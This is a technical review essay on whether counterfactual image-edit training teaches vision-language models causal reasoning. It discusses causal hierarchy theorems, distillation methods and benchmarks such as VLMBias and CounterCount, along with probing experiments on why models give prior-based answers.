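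One condition is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward, which is true of a model that captions pictures. The other, domain dependence, is that no single decision rule is best for every set of probabilities the world could have. If one rule were always best, the agent could follow it without knowing anything about the world.

The proof finds the point at which the agent's guess switches. Suppose an agent must guess, without looking, whether a beach umbrella has fallen over, and gets one point for being right. We tell it that with probability q a machine made a strong wind blow, and that otherwise someone held the umbrella upright. If wind topples the umbrella with probability p, the chance that it is down is qp, so a perfect agent guesses "down" only when qp is more than one half. If we raise q slowly and the guess switches at q = 0.625, then p must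 be 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8.

We can do the same with the wind turned off, mixing in cases where someone laid the umbrella flat. If the agent's guess switches at q = 0.556, the umbrella falls with probability 0.1 when there is no wind. The probability was 0.8 with wind, so wind topples umbrellas. A third round, in which we don't control the wind, might show that the umbrella is down 24 percent of the time, which implies that the wind blows on 20 percent of days. We have now recovered the whole causal model from the agent's guesses about the umbrella, without asking it about the wind.

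Agents don't have to be perfect for this to work. In 1,000 simulated worlds with two hidden variables, Richens and Everitt could recover the direction of causation about 90 percent of the time, even when they allowed the agents regret of up to 30 percent of the difference in payoff between the two decisions.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for counterfactual training. The theorem holds regardless of the agent's design or training, and Richens and Everitt list moving an object in an image among their examples of interventions. A model that answers correctly after every such change must, it seems, have learned a causal model.

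### What data from one level leave open

However, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It states that for almost any causal system, complete data from one of Pearl's levels (association, intervention and counterfactuals) are not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

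One of their examples shows the gap between association and intervention. Half of all patients take a drug, and half recover both among those who take it and among those who don't, so the drug and recovery are unrelated in the data. The drug may do nothing. It could also be that the recovery rate would rise to 75 percent if everyone took the drug, but the patients it would help happen to be the ones who don't take it. The records would be the same in both cases.

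A trial would settle that question, but not what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an example in which half of all people recover whether everyone gets the drug or nobody does. This would happen if the drug did nothing, or if it cured half the population and harmed the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. No trial of the drug, however large, can distinguish the two cases.

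The two theorems don't conflict. Richens and Everitt assume an agent that already does well under every intervention, which amounts to a great deal of information at Pearl's second level. They show that this information is enough to answer every other question at that level. They don't show that the agent could learn it from its training data, and they say that it cannot if the data don't determine the causal model. Their result also doesn't extend to the third level.

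Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that their theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible. Extra assumptions can allow inference from one level to another, and a model might have useful assumptions built in or learn them from text, which contains many reports of what happened when somebody did something. But then much of the model's success would come from the assumptions or the text, not from the edited pairs alone.

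### The system that an image edit intervenes on

Edited pairs contain data from an intervention. When someone recolours an apple and "a red apple" stops being true, we learn how changing the colour affects whether the caption is true. The rule that connects pictures to true captions is unusually easy to learn about. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which one variable copies another, so experiments also answer the counterfactual questions. Similarly, if the picture fully determines whether a caption is true, knowing the rule also tells us whether the caption would have been true had this apple been green. Counterfactual training can therefore teach counterfactuals in this limited sense.

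The scene is a different system. The back yard example has a batter and a friend who may be running to catch the ball. Suppose half the photographs show a hit and half show a miss, and the friend is running in 90 percent of the hits and 10 percent of the misses. This could be because hits make the friend run. It could also be because the two are doing a drill in which a timer signals when the batter should hit and when the friend should run, and neither pays attention to the other.

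If we forced the batter to miss, the friend would run 10 percent of the time in the first world and 50 percent in the second. But the photographs, the edited pairs and the correct captions are the same in both worlds. The edited pairs are the same because an edit that removes the contact between bat and ball leaves the friend as he was. A model therefore can't learn from any number of these pictures which world they came from.

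It may even lose some of the evidence. Suppose editors turn every hit into a miss and every miss into a hit, and the training data include both versions. The friend is now running in half the pictures of hits and half the pictures of misses. In the first world, the friend ran because of the hit, but the edits make running look irrelevant to whether there was a hit. This is probably what we want for judging the caption "the player hits the ball", as long as the contact is visible, but it teaches the model the wrong thing about what hits lead to.

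Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires the best policy to change under some interventions (domain dependence). They prove that the same policy is best under every intervention if the agent's information includes everything that influences the payoff. A picture that clearly shows whether the bat touches the ball gives a model all it needs to judge the caption, so looking at the bat is the best rule whatever causes people to run. The agent on the beach had to know about wind only because it couldn't see the umbrella.

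Pictures sometimes hide what the caption describes. If the batter's body blocks the view of the ball, the running friend is useful evidence, and a model that judged such pictures well under every change to the scene would need to know why he runs. But an editor can't change whether the bat hits the ball if the picture doesn't show it. Edits work best on visible details, where the theorem doesn't apply.

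Describing the picture at a higher level doesn't avoid the problem. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to high-level variables built from low-level ones, as "the friend is running" is built from the pixels that show him.

### Edited outcomes and video

Edits could show results as well as actions, as in CF-VLM's prompt, where a missed ball drops to the ground. If those results were accurate, the data would contain information about the scene's causes that ordinary edits lack.

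For a model to benefit, the results would have to come from a more reliable source than a language model's guess, since otherwise the model learns the guess. The task would also have to hide the result, so that the model sees the swing and must predict where the ball ends up. If the picture shows a ball on the ground and the caption mentions it, the model can match the two without connecting either to the miss.

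Video makes this kind of task easy to set up, because we can stop the recording after the swing and ask what comes next. It also shows the order of events, which rules out many explanations. For example, the friend's run can't have caused a hit that came before it. But order alone doesn't distinguish the two worlds in the yard, since the timer goes off before both the hit and the run. Ordinary video only records what happened, like the patients' records, in which the treatment also came before the recovery. Ibeling and Icard show that even experiments generally aren't enough to determine counterfactuals when we know the order of events.

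Video of deliberate, randomised actions would be better. If a coin toss decides when a robot swings and misses, the timer can no longer explain why the friend runs after hits. Such video gives a model data from interventions on the scene itself, but it still doesn't show what would have happened on one particular swing had it gone differently.

A physics simulator could produce counterfactual pairs in Pearl's sense. We could run the same pitch twice, with the same wind and spin, and move only the bat. Everything hidden would stay fixed, so any difference between the recordings would result from moving the bat. A model that saw each recording only up to the swing and correctly predicted where the ball went would have to have learned how the bat affects the ball, at least in the simulator's physics.

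## Does it help to train on how the answer should change?

An edited pair adds one thing to ordinary training data, the difference between its two versions. Many training methods leave the model to learn that difference from two separate examples. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces cross-world distillation, which makes the difference a training target. The "worlds" are the original and edited pictures.

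Some evidence suggests that models need training on how the answer should change. *STAR* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on edited pairs before any further training. The test used pairs where the model answered correctly about the original picture and could read the decisive detail in both versions when the rest of the picture was covered. On the full edited picture, the models still gave the original answer 10.6 to 12.2 percent of the time.

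### Matching the teacher's shift

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Here the student generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. In the main version, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, and the teacher's prompt also contains a hint, a short answer that the base model generated.

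Let A be the original picture and B the edited one. They share a question but have different right answers. The student's probabilities for the next token are p_S^A and p_S^B, and the teacher's are p_T^A and p_T^B. The first part of the loss compares student and teacher on each picture:

L_world = KL(p_S^A ‖ p_T^A) + KL(p_S^B ‖ p_T^B)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The second part, the transition loss, compares how much each model's probabilities shift between the pictures:

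Δ_S = log p_S^A − log p_S^B and Δ_T = log p_T^A − log p_T^B

L_trans = KL(softmax(Δ_S) ‖ softmax(Δ_T))

The softmax of Δ_S is the ratio p_S^A / p_S^B for each token, rescaled so that the ratios add up to 1. L_world and L_trans are both averages over the answer's tokens, and the total loss is L_world + λ · L_trans, with λ set to 1.

Suppose an editor has turned a red apple green, and the question is what colour the apple is, with the options "red" and "green". The probabilities in the table are invented.

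| Model | "Red" for the red apple | "Red" for the green apple | Softmax of the shift, "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Accurate teacher | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Teacher biased towards "red" | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The accurate teacher's ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for "red" and 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9 for "green". These rescale to 0.99 and 0.01. The student's probabilities don't change with the apple, so both of its ratios are 1 and rescale to 0.50 each. Its transition loss is about 1.5.

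For both pictures, the biased teacher's odds on "red" are 18 times the accurate teacher's, perhaps because apples are usually red. The biased teacher labels the green apple red, so L_world pushes the student towards a wrong answer. But the factor of 18 appears in both p_T^A and p_T^B and cancels in their ratio, so the transition target doesn't change.

Sun and colleagues state this generally in their Proposition 1, using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding the same numbers to the teacher's logits for both pictures, or to the student's, leaves the transition loss unchanged but generally changes L_world. So the transition loss has no gradient in any direction that changes the student's logits equally for both pictures, and the student can't lower it by becoming more inclined to say "red" in general.

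The proposition doesn't show that the teacher's shift is right. If the teacher mistakes the green apple for a yellow one, the student learns that shift too. A shared error also remains in training because L_world contains it, so a student that copied the biased teacher exactly would have zero loss and call the green apple red.

Any student that matches the teacher on both pictures has a transition loss of zero, so the extra term doesn't change what a perfect student would learn. It can only help by changing which mistakes an imperfect student corrects first. This could still matter a lot, since the larger of the two students trains for only about 50 updates. Sun and colleagues say that whether matching the shift improves answers is an empirical question.

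### Results with and without the transition loss

To make the pairs, Sun and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions about pictures. For each question, the model chose a wrong option that one local edit to the picture could make true, and wrote an instruction for that edit. An image editor then made the edit, and another model checked the result. The 5,079 questions yielded 2,959 usable pairs. These form a dataset called CWBench, split into 2,365 pairs for training and 594 for testing.

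The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B in percent. The last column is the average over seven standard benchmarks.

| Training | Original picture right | Edited picture right | Both right | Standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 79.5 | 47.6 | 77.3 |
| Self-distillation on original pictures | 74.7 | 80.0 | 60.6 | 79.8 |
| Both pictures, no transition loss | 72.7 | 81.3 | 59.1 | 79.4 |
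| Both pictures, with transition loss | 78.1 | 82.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 |

Self-distillation is the strongest baseline. Sun and colleagues trained all the baselines on CWBench's training split, but their ablation lists only the loss on original pictures for self-distillation. The full method's 5.2-point lead on pairs therefore reflects both the edited pictures and the transition loss.

The third row separates the effect of the edited pictures from that of the transition loss. Adding edited pictures without the transition loss slightly lowers both pair accuracy and the standard average. Adding the transition loss then raises pair accuracy by 6.7 points, or about 40 test pairs, and the standard average by 1.5 points. This second comparison is the best evidence for the method because only the loss differs.

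The size of the effect is less certain. In a separate test of different values of λ, the standard average without the transition loss is 77.7 percent rather than 79.4, which would make the benefit larger. In the same test, the average is 77.6 percent with λ at 4, so putting too much weight on the shift removes the benefit.

Other experiments also suggest that edited data need a suitable loss. *Learning More from Less* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ChartCF, which trains models on pairs of charts. A language model changes the plotting code, for example by shortening bar A so that the answer to "Which bar is higher?" becomes B. The same software draws both charts, so neither has traces left by an image editor.

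ChartCF's losses reward the model for preferring the original answer to the edited chart's answer when it is shown the original chart. They also reward it for giving the original answer a higher probability on the original chart than on the edited one. On CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers, Qwen2.5-VL scored 61.4 percent before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 original charts raised this to 65.9 percent, and adding their 4,000 edited versions gave a slightly lower score of 65.1 percent. Training on the same pairs with ChartCF's losses gave 68.9 percent.

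This comparison is less controlled than the one for cross-world distillation, because Bao and colleagues replaced the whole training objective instead of adding one term. Still, in both cases the edited examples did not improve results under the ordinary loss. Zou and colleagues got slightly better results with 6,176 edited pairs and no transition loss. Adding the edited pictures to three versions of their training raised the average score over six benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

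The difference may arise because their student writes a separate answer for each picture. In cross-world distillation, the student writes an answer only for the original picture, and training reuses that text with the edited picture. If the answer begins by describing a red apple and the apple is green in the edited picture, the student has to continue a false description. Short answers would mostly avoid this problem.

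### What the pair score measures

Pair accuracy is a stricter test of sensitivity than accuracy on single pictures, but most of the improvement on CWBench was on the original pictures. Between the first and last rows of the table, accuracy rose 16 points on the originals and 3 on the edited pictures. The edited pictures were easier from the start, probably because the instructions ruled out edits to tiny details, but the original questions could be about them.

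If success on one picture were independent of success on the other, pair accuracy would equal the product of the two single-picture accuracies. For the four rows, that product is 49.2, 59.8, 59.1 and 64.7 percent, very close to the actual pair accuracies of 47.6, 60.6, 59.1 and 65.8 percent. A model that often gave the same answer for both pictures would score well below the product, but even the untrained model scores only slightly below it. Training seems mainly to have raised accuracy on each picture, rather than to have fixed a widespread failure to change the answer between pictures.

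The test pairs also come from the same pipeline as the training pairs, so they share question sources and an image editor, and tend to involve the same kinds of edits. The editor always returns a square image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a model might recognise edited pictures by their shape. This shortcut is less useful in CWBench, where each edited picture has its own right answer, than in CF-VLM, where the losses always favour the original pair. It could still help a model rule out the answer that the rest of the scene suggests.

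Some labels may be wrong too. Sun and colleagues say that the checking model accepts a pair only if the right answer changes, but the prompt they print has it judge how faithfully the edit follows the instruction and doesn't include the question. They also report that their small student beats much larger models on CWBench, including DeepSeek-V4.1, which got 43.4 percent of pairs right. This is weak evidence for the method, since the student had trained on data from the same pipeline as the benchmark.

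The seven standard benchmarks are a more independent test. The full method beats the strongest baseline on them by 1.2 points on average, with gains on six and a small loss on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge.

### What happens when the teacher is wrong

To test Proposition 1, Sun and colleagues added errors to the teacher's logits. The error was the same for both pictures in one condition and had opposite signs in the other. The table shows pair accuracy, in percent, at the larger of two error sizes.

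| Error in the teacher's logits | Without transition loss | With transition loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Same for both pictures | 47.0 | 64.0 |
| Opposite for the two pictures | 56.0 | 55.2 |

A shared error does little damage when the transition loss is present. The proposition doesn't guarantee this much protection, because L_world still contains the error. Opposite errors corrupt the shift that the student learns from the teacher, and the method then loses its whole advantage.

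How well the method works therefore depends on which kind of error real teachers make. A general preference for "red" affects both pictures about equally, whereas misreading the edited detail affects only one. Sun and colleagues don't report how often their teacher's shifts were wrong.

The choice of teacher also matters more than they suggest. When a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, taught the student, pair accuracy with the transition loss was only 55.4 percent, compared with 49.5 for ordinary distillation from the same teacher. The transition loss may well help with either teacher, but using the student's own copy with a hint raises the baseline by 11 points, which is more than the transition loss adds. (It is unclear which teacher the test with deliberate errors used. The description names the larger model, but the scores without errors are those from self-distillation.)

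### Do any of these methods test selectivity?

The two pictures in every CWBench pair have different right answers, so the training data contain no example in which the picture changes but the answer should stay the same. Sun and colleagues do test selectivity, however, by replacing the question with one unrelated to the edited region and checking whether the model answers it correctly. The untrained model scores 59.9 percent, self-distillation 66.5 percent and the full method 73.6 percent.

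This is encouraging, because a model that just reacted to any edit should not have improved. But a model could also score higher by getting better at answering questions in general. The share of correct answers that change after an irrelevant edit would be a more direct measure. There is also no score for training on both pictures without the transition loss, so we can't tell whether that loss produced the gain. Unrelated questions are also a fairly easy control. A harder one would ask for the apple's color after an edit to its size, when the answer should still be "red".

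Bao and colleagues evaluate ChartCF only on standard chart benchmarks. They also trained on pairs in which irrelevant elements, such as colours or unrelated data points, changed along with the element that determines the answer. This lowered the CharXiv score from 67.1 to 64.6 percent. A loss based on the difference between two charts rewards the use of any difference, so the extra changes give the model more shortcuts. But the right answer also changed in these pairs, so they neither teach a model to ignore harmless edits nor test whether it does.

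In *CFPO*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reward change without specifying what the new answer should be. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. For each answer, they find the image features the model attends to most, replace them with an average of all the image features, and reward the model if its predictions change. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 55.3 percent with one standard algorithm and from 55.6 to 58.5 percent with another.

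This bonus risks favouring sensitivity to whatever the model already attends to. If the model relies on the player's shirt to answer a question about the bat, blanking out the shirt changes its prediction and earns the bonus. The separate reward for correct answers discourages this only when the shirt leads to a wrong answer. With too much weight on the bonus, training with the second algorithm became unstable and performance fell. Yu and colleagues don't test whether answers stay the same under irrelevant changes.

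The method that comes closest to training selectivity works on video. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) flip a video from left to right or play it backwards. A language model reads each question beforehand and decides whether the change should affect the answer. After a flip, the video model earns a reward for changing its answer if the question is which way a car is moving, and for keeping its answer if the question is what colour the car is. A further bonus depends on doing well on both the original and changed videos. The method doesn't require the right answer for the changed video, so a wrong answer can earn the reward as long as it is different from the original answer.

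When two paired videos had different right answers, Qwen3-VL-4B got both right 45.4 percent of the time before training, 48.2 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 54.8 percent with this method. Doubling the number of answers per question in ordinary training raised the score only to 50.2, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. When Du and colleagues kept the changed videos in the reward but stopped training on the model's answers to them, the score fell to 48.8. The method also improved results on videos with reordered segments, a change that the training never used.

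These scores measure only sensitivity. The main results include no separate score for questions whose answers should stay the same, although half of the method's logic depends on them. This test would be easy to add, since asking for the car's colour before and after a flip needs no new videos or labels.

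## Does training improve what a model sees or how it uses what it sees?

A model that answers "two" when asked how many legs a three-legged bird has may have missed the third leg, or it may have registered the leg and given the usual answer anyway. Training on edited pairs could fix either problem. Teaching the model to see legs better should help with all sorts of pictures, but teaching it to rely on what it sees only helps with things it already sees fairly well.

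Some simple probability makes the difference clearer. A model that weighed its evidence correctly would use this rule:

odds of three legs to two = (how much better the picture fits three legs than two) × (odds before looking)

Suppose the model's encoding of a picture fits a bird with three legs 20 times better than one with two, but the model assigns a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000 to a bird having three legs. The odds of three legs are then about 1 to 50, so the model answers "two". This is a sensible policy outside a test because three-legged birds are rare.

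Training could sharpen the visual evidence, raising the likelihood ratio for three legs over two from 20 to 2,000, and the model would then answer "three". It would also answer "three" if the ratio stayed at 20 and training made the model's prior probabilities for the two counts equal. But with equal priors, the model is more likely to miscount an ordinary bird's legs when a nearby twig looks a bit like a leg.

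### How often leading models give the prior answer

Vo and colleagues measured the problem in 2025 with VLMBias, a benchmark whose edited images show familiar things with a detail changed, such as a puma with five legs, a shoe with four Adidas-like stripes or a chessboard with a piece missing. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unedited images. On the edited images, their average accuracy was 17 percent overall and 2 percent on animal legs. About three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version instead of the edited one.

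Some VLMBias items are hard even for people, who scored between about 45 and 96 percent under a time limit. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs with mostly small counts, such as a rabbit with four ears, which people found easy. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which also covers missing parts, logos, colours and brain scans. The table gives accuracy in percent.

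| Test | Who answered | Ordinary images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | Average of five models from 2025 | 100 | 17.1 |
| PriVE-Bench | GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 |
| PriVE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 |
| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| CounterCount | Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| CounterCount | People | 98.9 | 97.5 |

The PriVE-Bench prompts mention the usual answer before asking the question, which probably lowers scores on edited images. CounterCount uses neutral questions and tests the most recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from mid-2026, scored below the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, which got 64.6 percent of the edited images right. However, Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for these results. Turning it on for four open models added only 3.8 points on average, but we can't infer from that how well the strongest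 reasoning models would do.

In CounterCount, 77 percent of the errors on edited images were the usual count. A model could give the usual count because it ignored the legs it saw, or because it couldn't make them out and the usual count was its best guess. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that models that counted badly would have spread their errors over many numbers, but a model guessing this way would not.

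One detail suggests that perception is part of the problem. Models gave the usual count for 64 to 67 percent of the images with a part removed, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with a part added. An extra tail is easier to notice than a missing leg.

### Reading the count inside the model

Researchers have to look inside the model to separate the two explanations. A model that writes answers takes in the question and the image as tokens, with each image token covering a small patch, and processes them in a series of layers. At every layer, each token has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The state of the prompt's last token at the last layer determines the first word of the answer.

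*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* uses probes to examine what these states contain. A probe is a small, separate network that learns to predict something from a larger model's state. The researchers trained one probe for each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B (Qwen-3B) to predict a count from one to nine. They trained the probes only on ordinary photographs in which the model had counted correctly, with no images of things like five-legged pumas, and then applied them to VLMBias.

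A probe tested whether any middle layer still contained the right count when the model gave the prior answer. To pass, the probe had to give that count a probability above 50 percent at a layer where it was over 90 percent accurate on new photographs. Qwen-3B met this standard in 49.8 percent of the cases and the larger Qwen-7B in 62.5 percent.

In about half of its failures, the smaller model seems to have represented the right count but not used it. This may be an overestimate, because a probe only has to pass the threshold at one of many layers. A useful baseline would be how often a count that is neither the right one nor the usual one passes the same test. In the other half, the model may have failed to see the right count, or the count may have been in the image tokens but never reached the last token, the only one probed.

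The image encoder probably isn't the main obstacle to counting legs. Vo and colleagues report that simple linear probes on the image encoders of vision-language models identified leg counts with 95 percent accuracy. But a probe has only one task and no prior that birds have two legs, so it can output "three" based on evidence that a strong prior would reasonably outweigh in a full model.

### Swapping internal states

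A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, the researchers ran Qwen-3B on an ordinary picture and on its edited partner, with the same question. They copied the last token's state at one layer from the edited run into the ordinary run, then let the remaining layers finish. Let t be the model's raw score for the edited count minus its raw score for the usual count. The effect of the swap is:

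Δt = t(ordinary run with swapped state) − t(ordinary run)

A positive value means the swap moved the answer towards the edited count. Across 197 pairs, swaps before about layer 21 had little effect. The average effect was 0.067 at layer 26, jumped to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the last layer. Almost all the jump came from layer 27's attention step, in which a token collects information from other tokens.

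A swap at the last layer replaces everything that determines the answer, so it must reproduce the edited run exactly. The figure for that layer therefore means that the edits raised t by only 0.301 on average, which multiplies the odds of the edited count against the usual one by e^0.301, or about 1.35. This very weak effect helps explain why the model got only 6 of the 197 edited pictures right.

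The late layers produce the answer, so they had to show some influence on it, and the results for the middle layers are more informative. In the middle layers, a probe can often read the right count from the last token's state, yet swapping that state hardly changes the answer. Across the pairs, a shift of one standard deviation in the probe's reading went with a change in t of 0.123 in the middle third of the network, compared with 0.876 in the last third. The link was also much closer in the late layers of Qwen-7B and LLaVA-7B, although the researchers tried the swaps only on Qwen-3B.

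The paper's other experiment, which blurs images step by step, is less convincing evidence that models ignore what is in the image. On RePOPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, about half of the answers never changed, even when the blur hid every outline. These answers were 93.3 percent correct, while overall accuracy fell from 92.7 to 56.8 percent. But a model that relies on the image when it is clear, and answers "no" whenever it can't detect anything, would also keep all its original "no" answers under blur, and they would be as accurate as they were on the clear images.

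If picture and prior compete inside the model, researchers should be able to shift the balance directly. According to *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues did this in 2025 with a dataset called Visual CounterFact. They used contrasting images to study the competition and to construct steering directions, which are patterns added to a model's internal states to change its output. Steering gives the model no new information about the picture, so if it works, that supports the view that the model already had the relevant information.

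### What fine-tuning on edited pairs changed

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen-3B on VLMBias pairs, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose from 11.6 to 65.2 percent, but some of the gain may come from memorised answers, which would make it weaker evidence for counterfactual training. The training images came from the benchmark, in 30 slightly altered versions each, and the paper describes no held-out set for the 65.2 percent.

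A shortcut could explain more of the improvement. The VLMBias edits to animals always add exactly one leg, and most of the other edits add or remove one element, so a model could learn to recognise an edited picture and answer with the usual number plus one. The training also required a five-part answer that names the object, describes the visual cues and reasons from them to a number. This format might help even without edited images.

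Training adjusted only the language model and left the image encoder unchanged, so any gains Qwen-3B made must have come from processing the same visual information differently. This suggests that training improved how the model uses what it sees rather than what it sees, but doesn't settle the question. Picking out and counting individual legs may happen partly in the language model, so training could improve that too.

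To locate the change, the researchers put groups of tuned layers into the untuned model. The tuned middle layers alone gave 24.3 percent accuracy. Replacing layers from the end backwards eventually raised accuracy to the full 65.2 percent, and the largest rise seems to have come between replacing the last 14 layers and the last 20. If training had changed only how the model weighs evidence at the very end, replacing the last few layers should have been enough. But the researchers point out that tuned and untuned layers may work badly together, so these figures locate the change only roughly.

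The best test would be to run the same probes and swaps before and after fine-tuning. If training improved perception, the probes should recover the right count from more pictures. If it changed how the model uses what it sees, the probes should recover the count about as often as before, but the count should have more influence on the answer. The paper ran its probes and swaps only on untuned models.

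### Sixteen examples instead of training

Wang and colleagues tested how far a model can improve without training. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the right answer, then asked about a new picture. The model's weights stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from abilities it already had. The questions covered leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces and the relative positions of objects.

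With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Its gains on edited images ranged from 12.3 to 39.8 points across the five tasks and averaged about 23, so the 27.2 figure may be a little high. The 32B version improved by 15.1 points on edited images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models the answer format, scores should have improved on both kinds of image.

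Vo and colleagues had found that examples do not help. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too few examples with too little variety in their answers. Their own study used 16 examples that covered the possible answers as evenly as possible, so that models would not favor an answer just because it was common. Gemini made their edited images and also generated or regenerated the ordinary ones. Using the same source for both removes the easiest version of the photograph shortcut in CF-VLM. Two people checked every image without knowing its intended answer.

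Further controls show that the content of the examples matters. The table gives Qwen3-VL 32B's percentage accuracy at counting legs in ordinary and edited images combined.

| Sixteen examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Counting animal legs | 54.4 |
| Counting animal legs, but with blank images | 28.4 |
| Counting simple shapes | 43.5 |
| Naming animal colours | 34.6 |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2 |

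The results with blank images rule out the possibility that the examples helped merely by teaching the model to answer "four" less often. With blank images, the model saw the same spread of answers, from one to five, but did worse than with no examples. That explanation was plausible because even random guesses between one and five would beat the model's 4 percent accuracy on edited animals.

Training on the simple shapes produced about half of the full gain, which is more surprising because they contain no strange animals. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model that its job is to count, without any hint that animals may have the wrong number of legs. A warning alone helped less in a study by Alzahrani and colleagues, which used different models and pictures. Telling models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw raised accuracy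 on edited images by 4.3 points.

The starting scores may be slightly too low, because the leg question gives "{4}" as a sample answer. This could bias a model towards four until it sees other answers.

### Attention, masking and missing skills

Wang and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image the models relied on. They used a tool that attaches approximate words to image tokens, then separated the tokens that suggest the prior answer, such as "peacock", from those that show the evidence, such as "leg". With 16 examples, all four models they examined attended less to the first group and more to the second.

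Attention shows where a model collects information, but not whether that information decides the answer. The researchers therefore hid some of the image tokens. When the models were given no examples, hiding the tokens that suggest the animal's identity raised Qwen3-VL 32B's leg-counting accuracy from 32.1 to 46.3 percent, while hiding the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2 percent. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy rose from 40.9 to 58.8 percent. Hiding part of an image adds no new information, so these models must already have had some of the evidence they needed.

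With 16 examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy instead fell from 54.4 to 24.3 percent when the researchers hid the tokens for the legs. Together, these results are good evidence that the examples work by getting the model to use the information in those tokens.

CounterCount found smaller effects of the same kind. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on edited images by 4.3 points. Strengthening attention to those parts raised it by 3.3 points, even though Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings for each model, which inflates the result. If too little attention were the whole problem, strengthening attention should have helped more.

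Examples also helped little when the model counted poorly, because a model can't rely on a count it is unable to make. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues then tested counts from 8 to 16 with plain shapes, which have no usual number to bias the answer. Sixteen examples helped with some counts and hurt with others, including 10 and 15.

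### Which reading fits better

For familiar objects and small counts, most of the evidence suggests that models see more than they use. They improve when researchers show them examples or hide the features that trigger an answer from prior knowledge, and neither method can build a new visual skill from scratch. The loss predicted at the start of this section also appears: with 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 29.4 points on edited leg counts but lost 6.3 points on ordinary ones. Better sight should have improved both, so the examples seem more likely to have changed which answers the model favors.

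Perception still matters, partly because the two explanations overlap. The less clearly a model perceives an animal's legs, the more it may rely on the species to answer. Vo and colleagues found that Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which had special training in counting, averaged 36 percent on VLMBias, about twice the average of the five leading models. They also gave the answer expected from prior knowledge less than half as often as those models. Their training may have made the visual evidence clearer, made them more likely to count, or both.

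PriVE-Bench tested adding a crop or an enlargement of the relevant part of the picture, which should help if a model simply can't make out a detail. The better of the two raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, but most of the six open models did slightly worse. On counting questions, enlargements lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average.

These results show that better use of existing evidence could produce large gains. They don't show that counterfactual training usually works this way, and cross-world distillation probably doesn't, since it mostly improved accuracy on the original pictures. For matching models, the clearest case is the method of Peleg and colleagues. It trains only CLIP's text encoder, so the image embeddings stay the same and the gains can't come from seeing pictures better.

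If counterfactual training mainly changes how a model weighs what it sees against its priors, it should help most where the model already has the skill but a strong prior interferes. Putting sixteen examples in the prompt would then be a natural baseline. This requires no training, but it makes every question slower and more expensive to answer. A trained model wouldn't need the examples, and training might also improve skills that examples can't.

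### Using evidence is not yet causal reasoning

If swapping internal states changes the model's answer, that shows only that those states help cause the answer. The leg-counting questions ask about something visible in the picture, so even if every layer represented the count perfectly and the count had full influence on the answer, this would show only that the model uses the visual evidence.

The same swap could test causal reasoning if the researchers changed the question. With the back yard picture, they could ask where the ball goes next and swap in an internal state that records a miss. A model that had connected the miss with its consequences should answer "the fence". A simpler test, which needs no access to the model's internal states, is to ask what footprints the three-legged bird would leave if it walked across wet sand. A model might correctly count three legs and still say that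 the bird would leave the prints of two feet.

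## Does sensitivity to edits carry over to questions about cause and effect?

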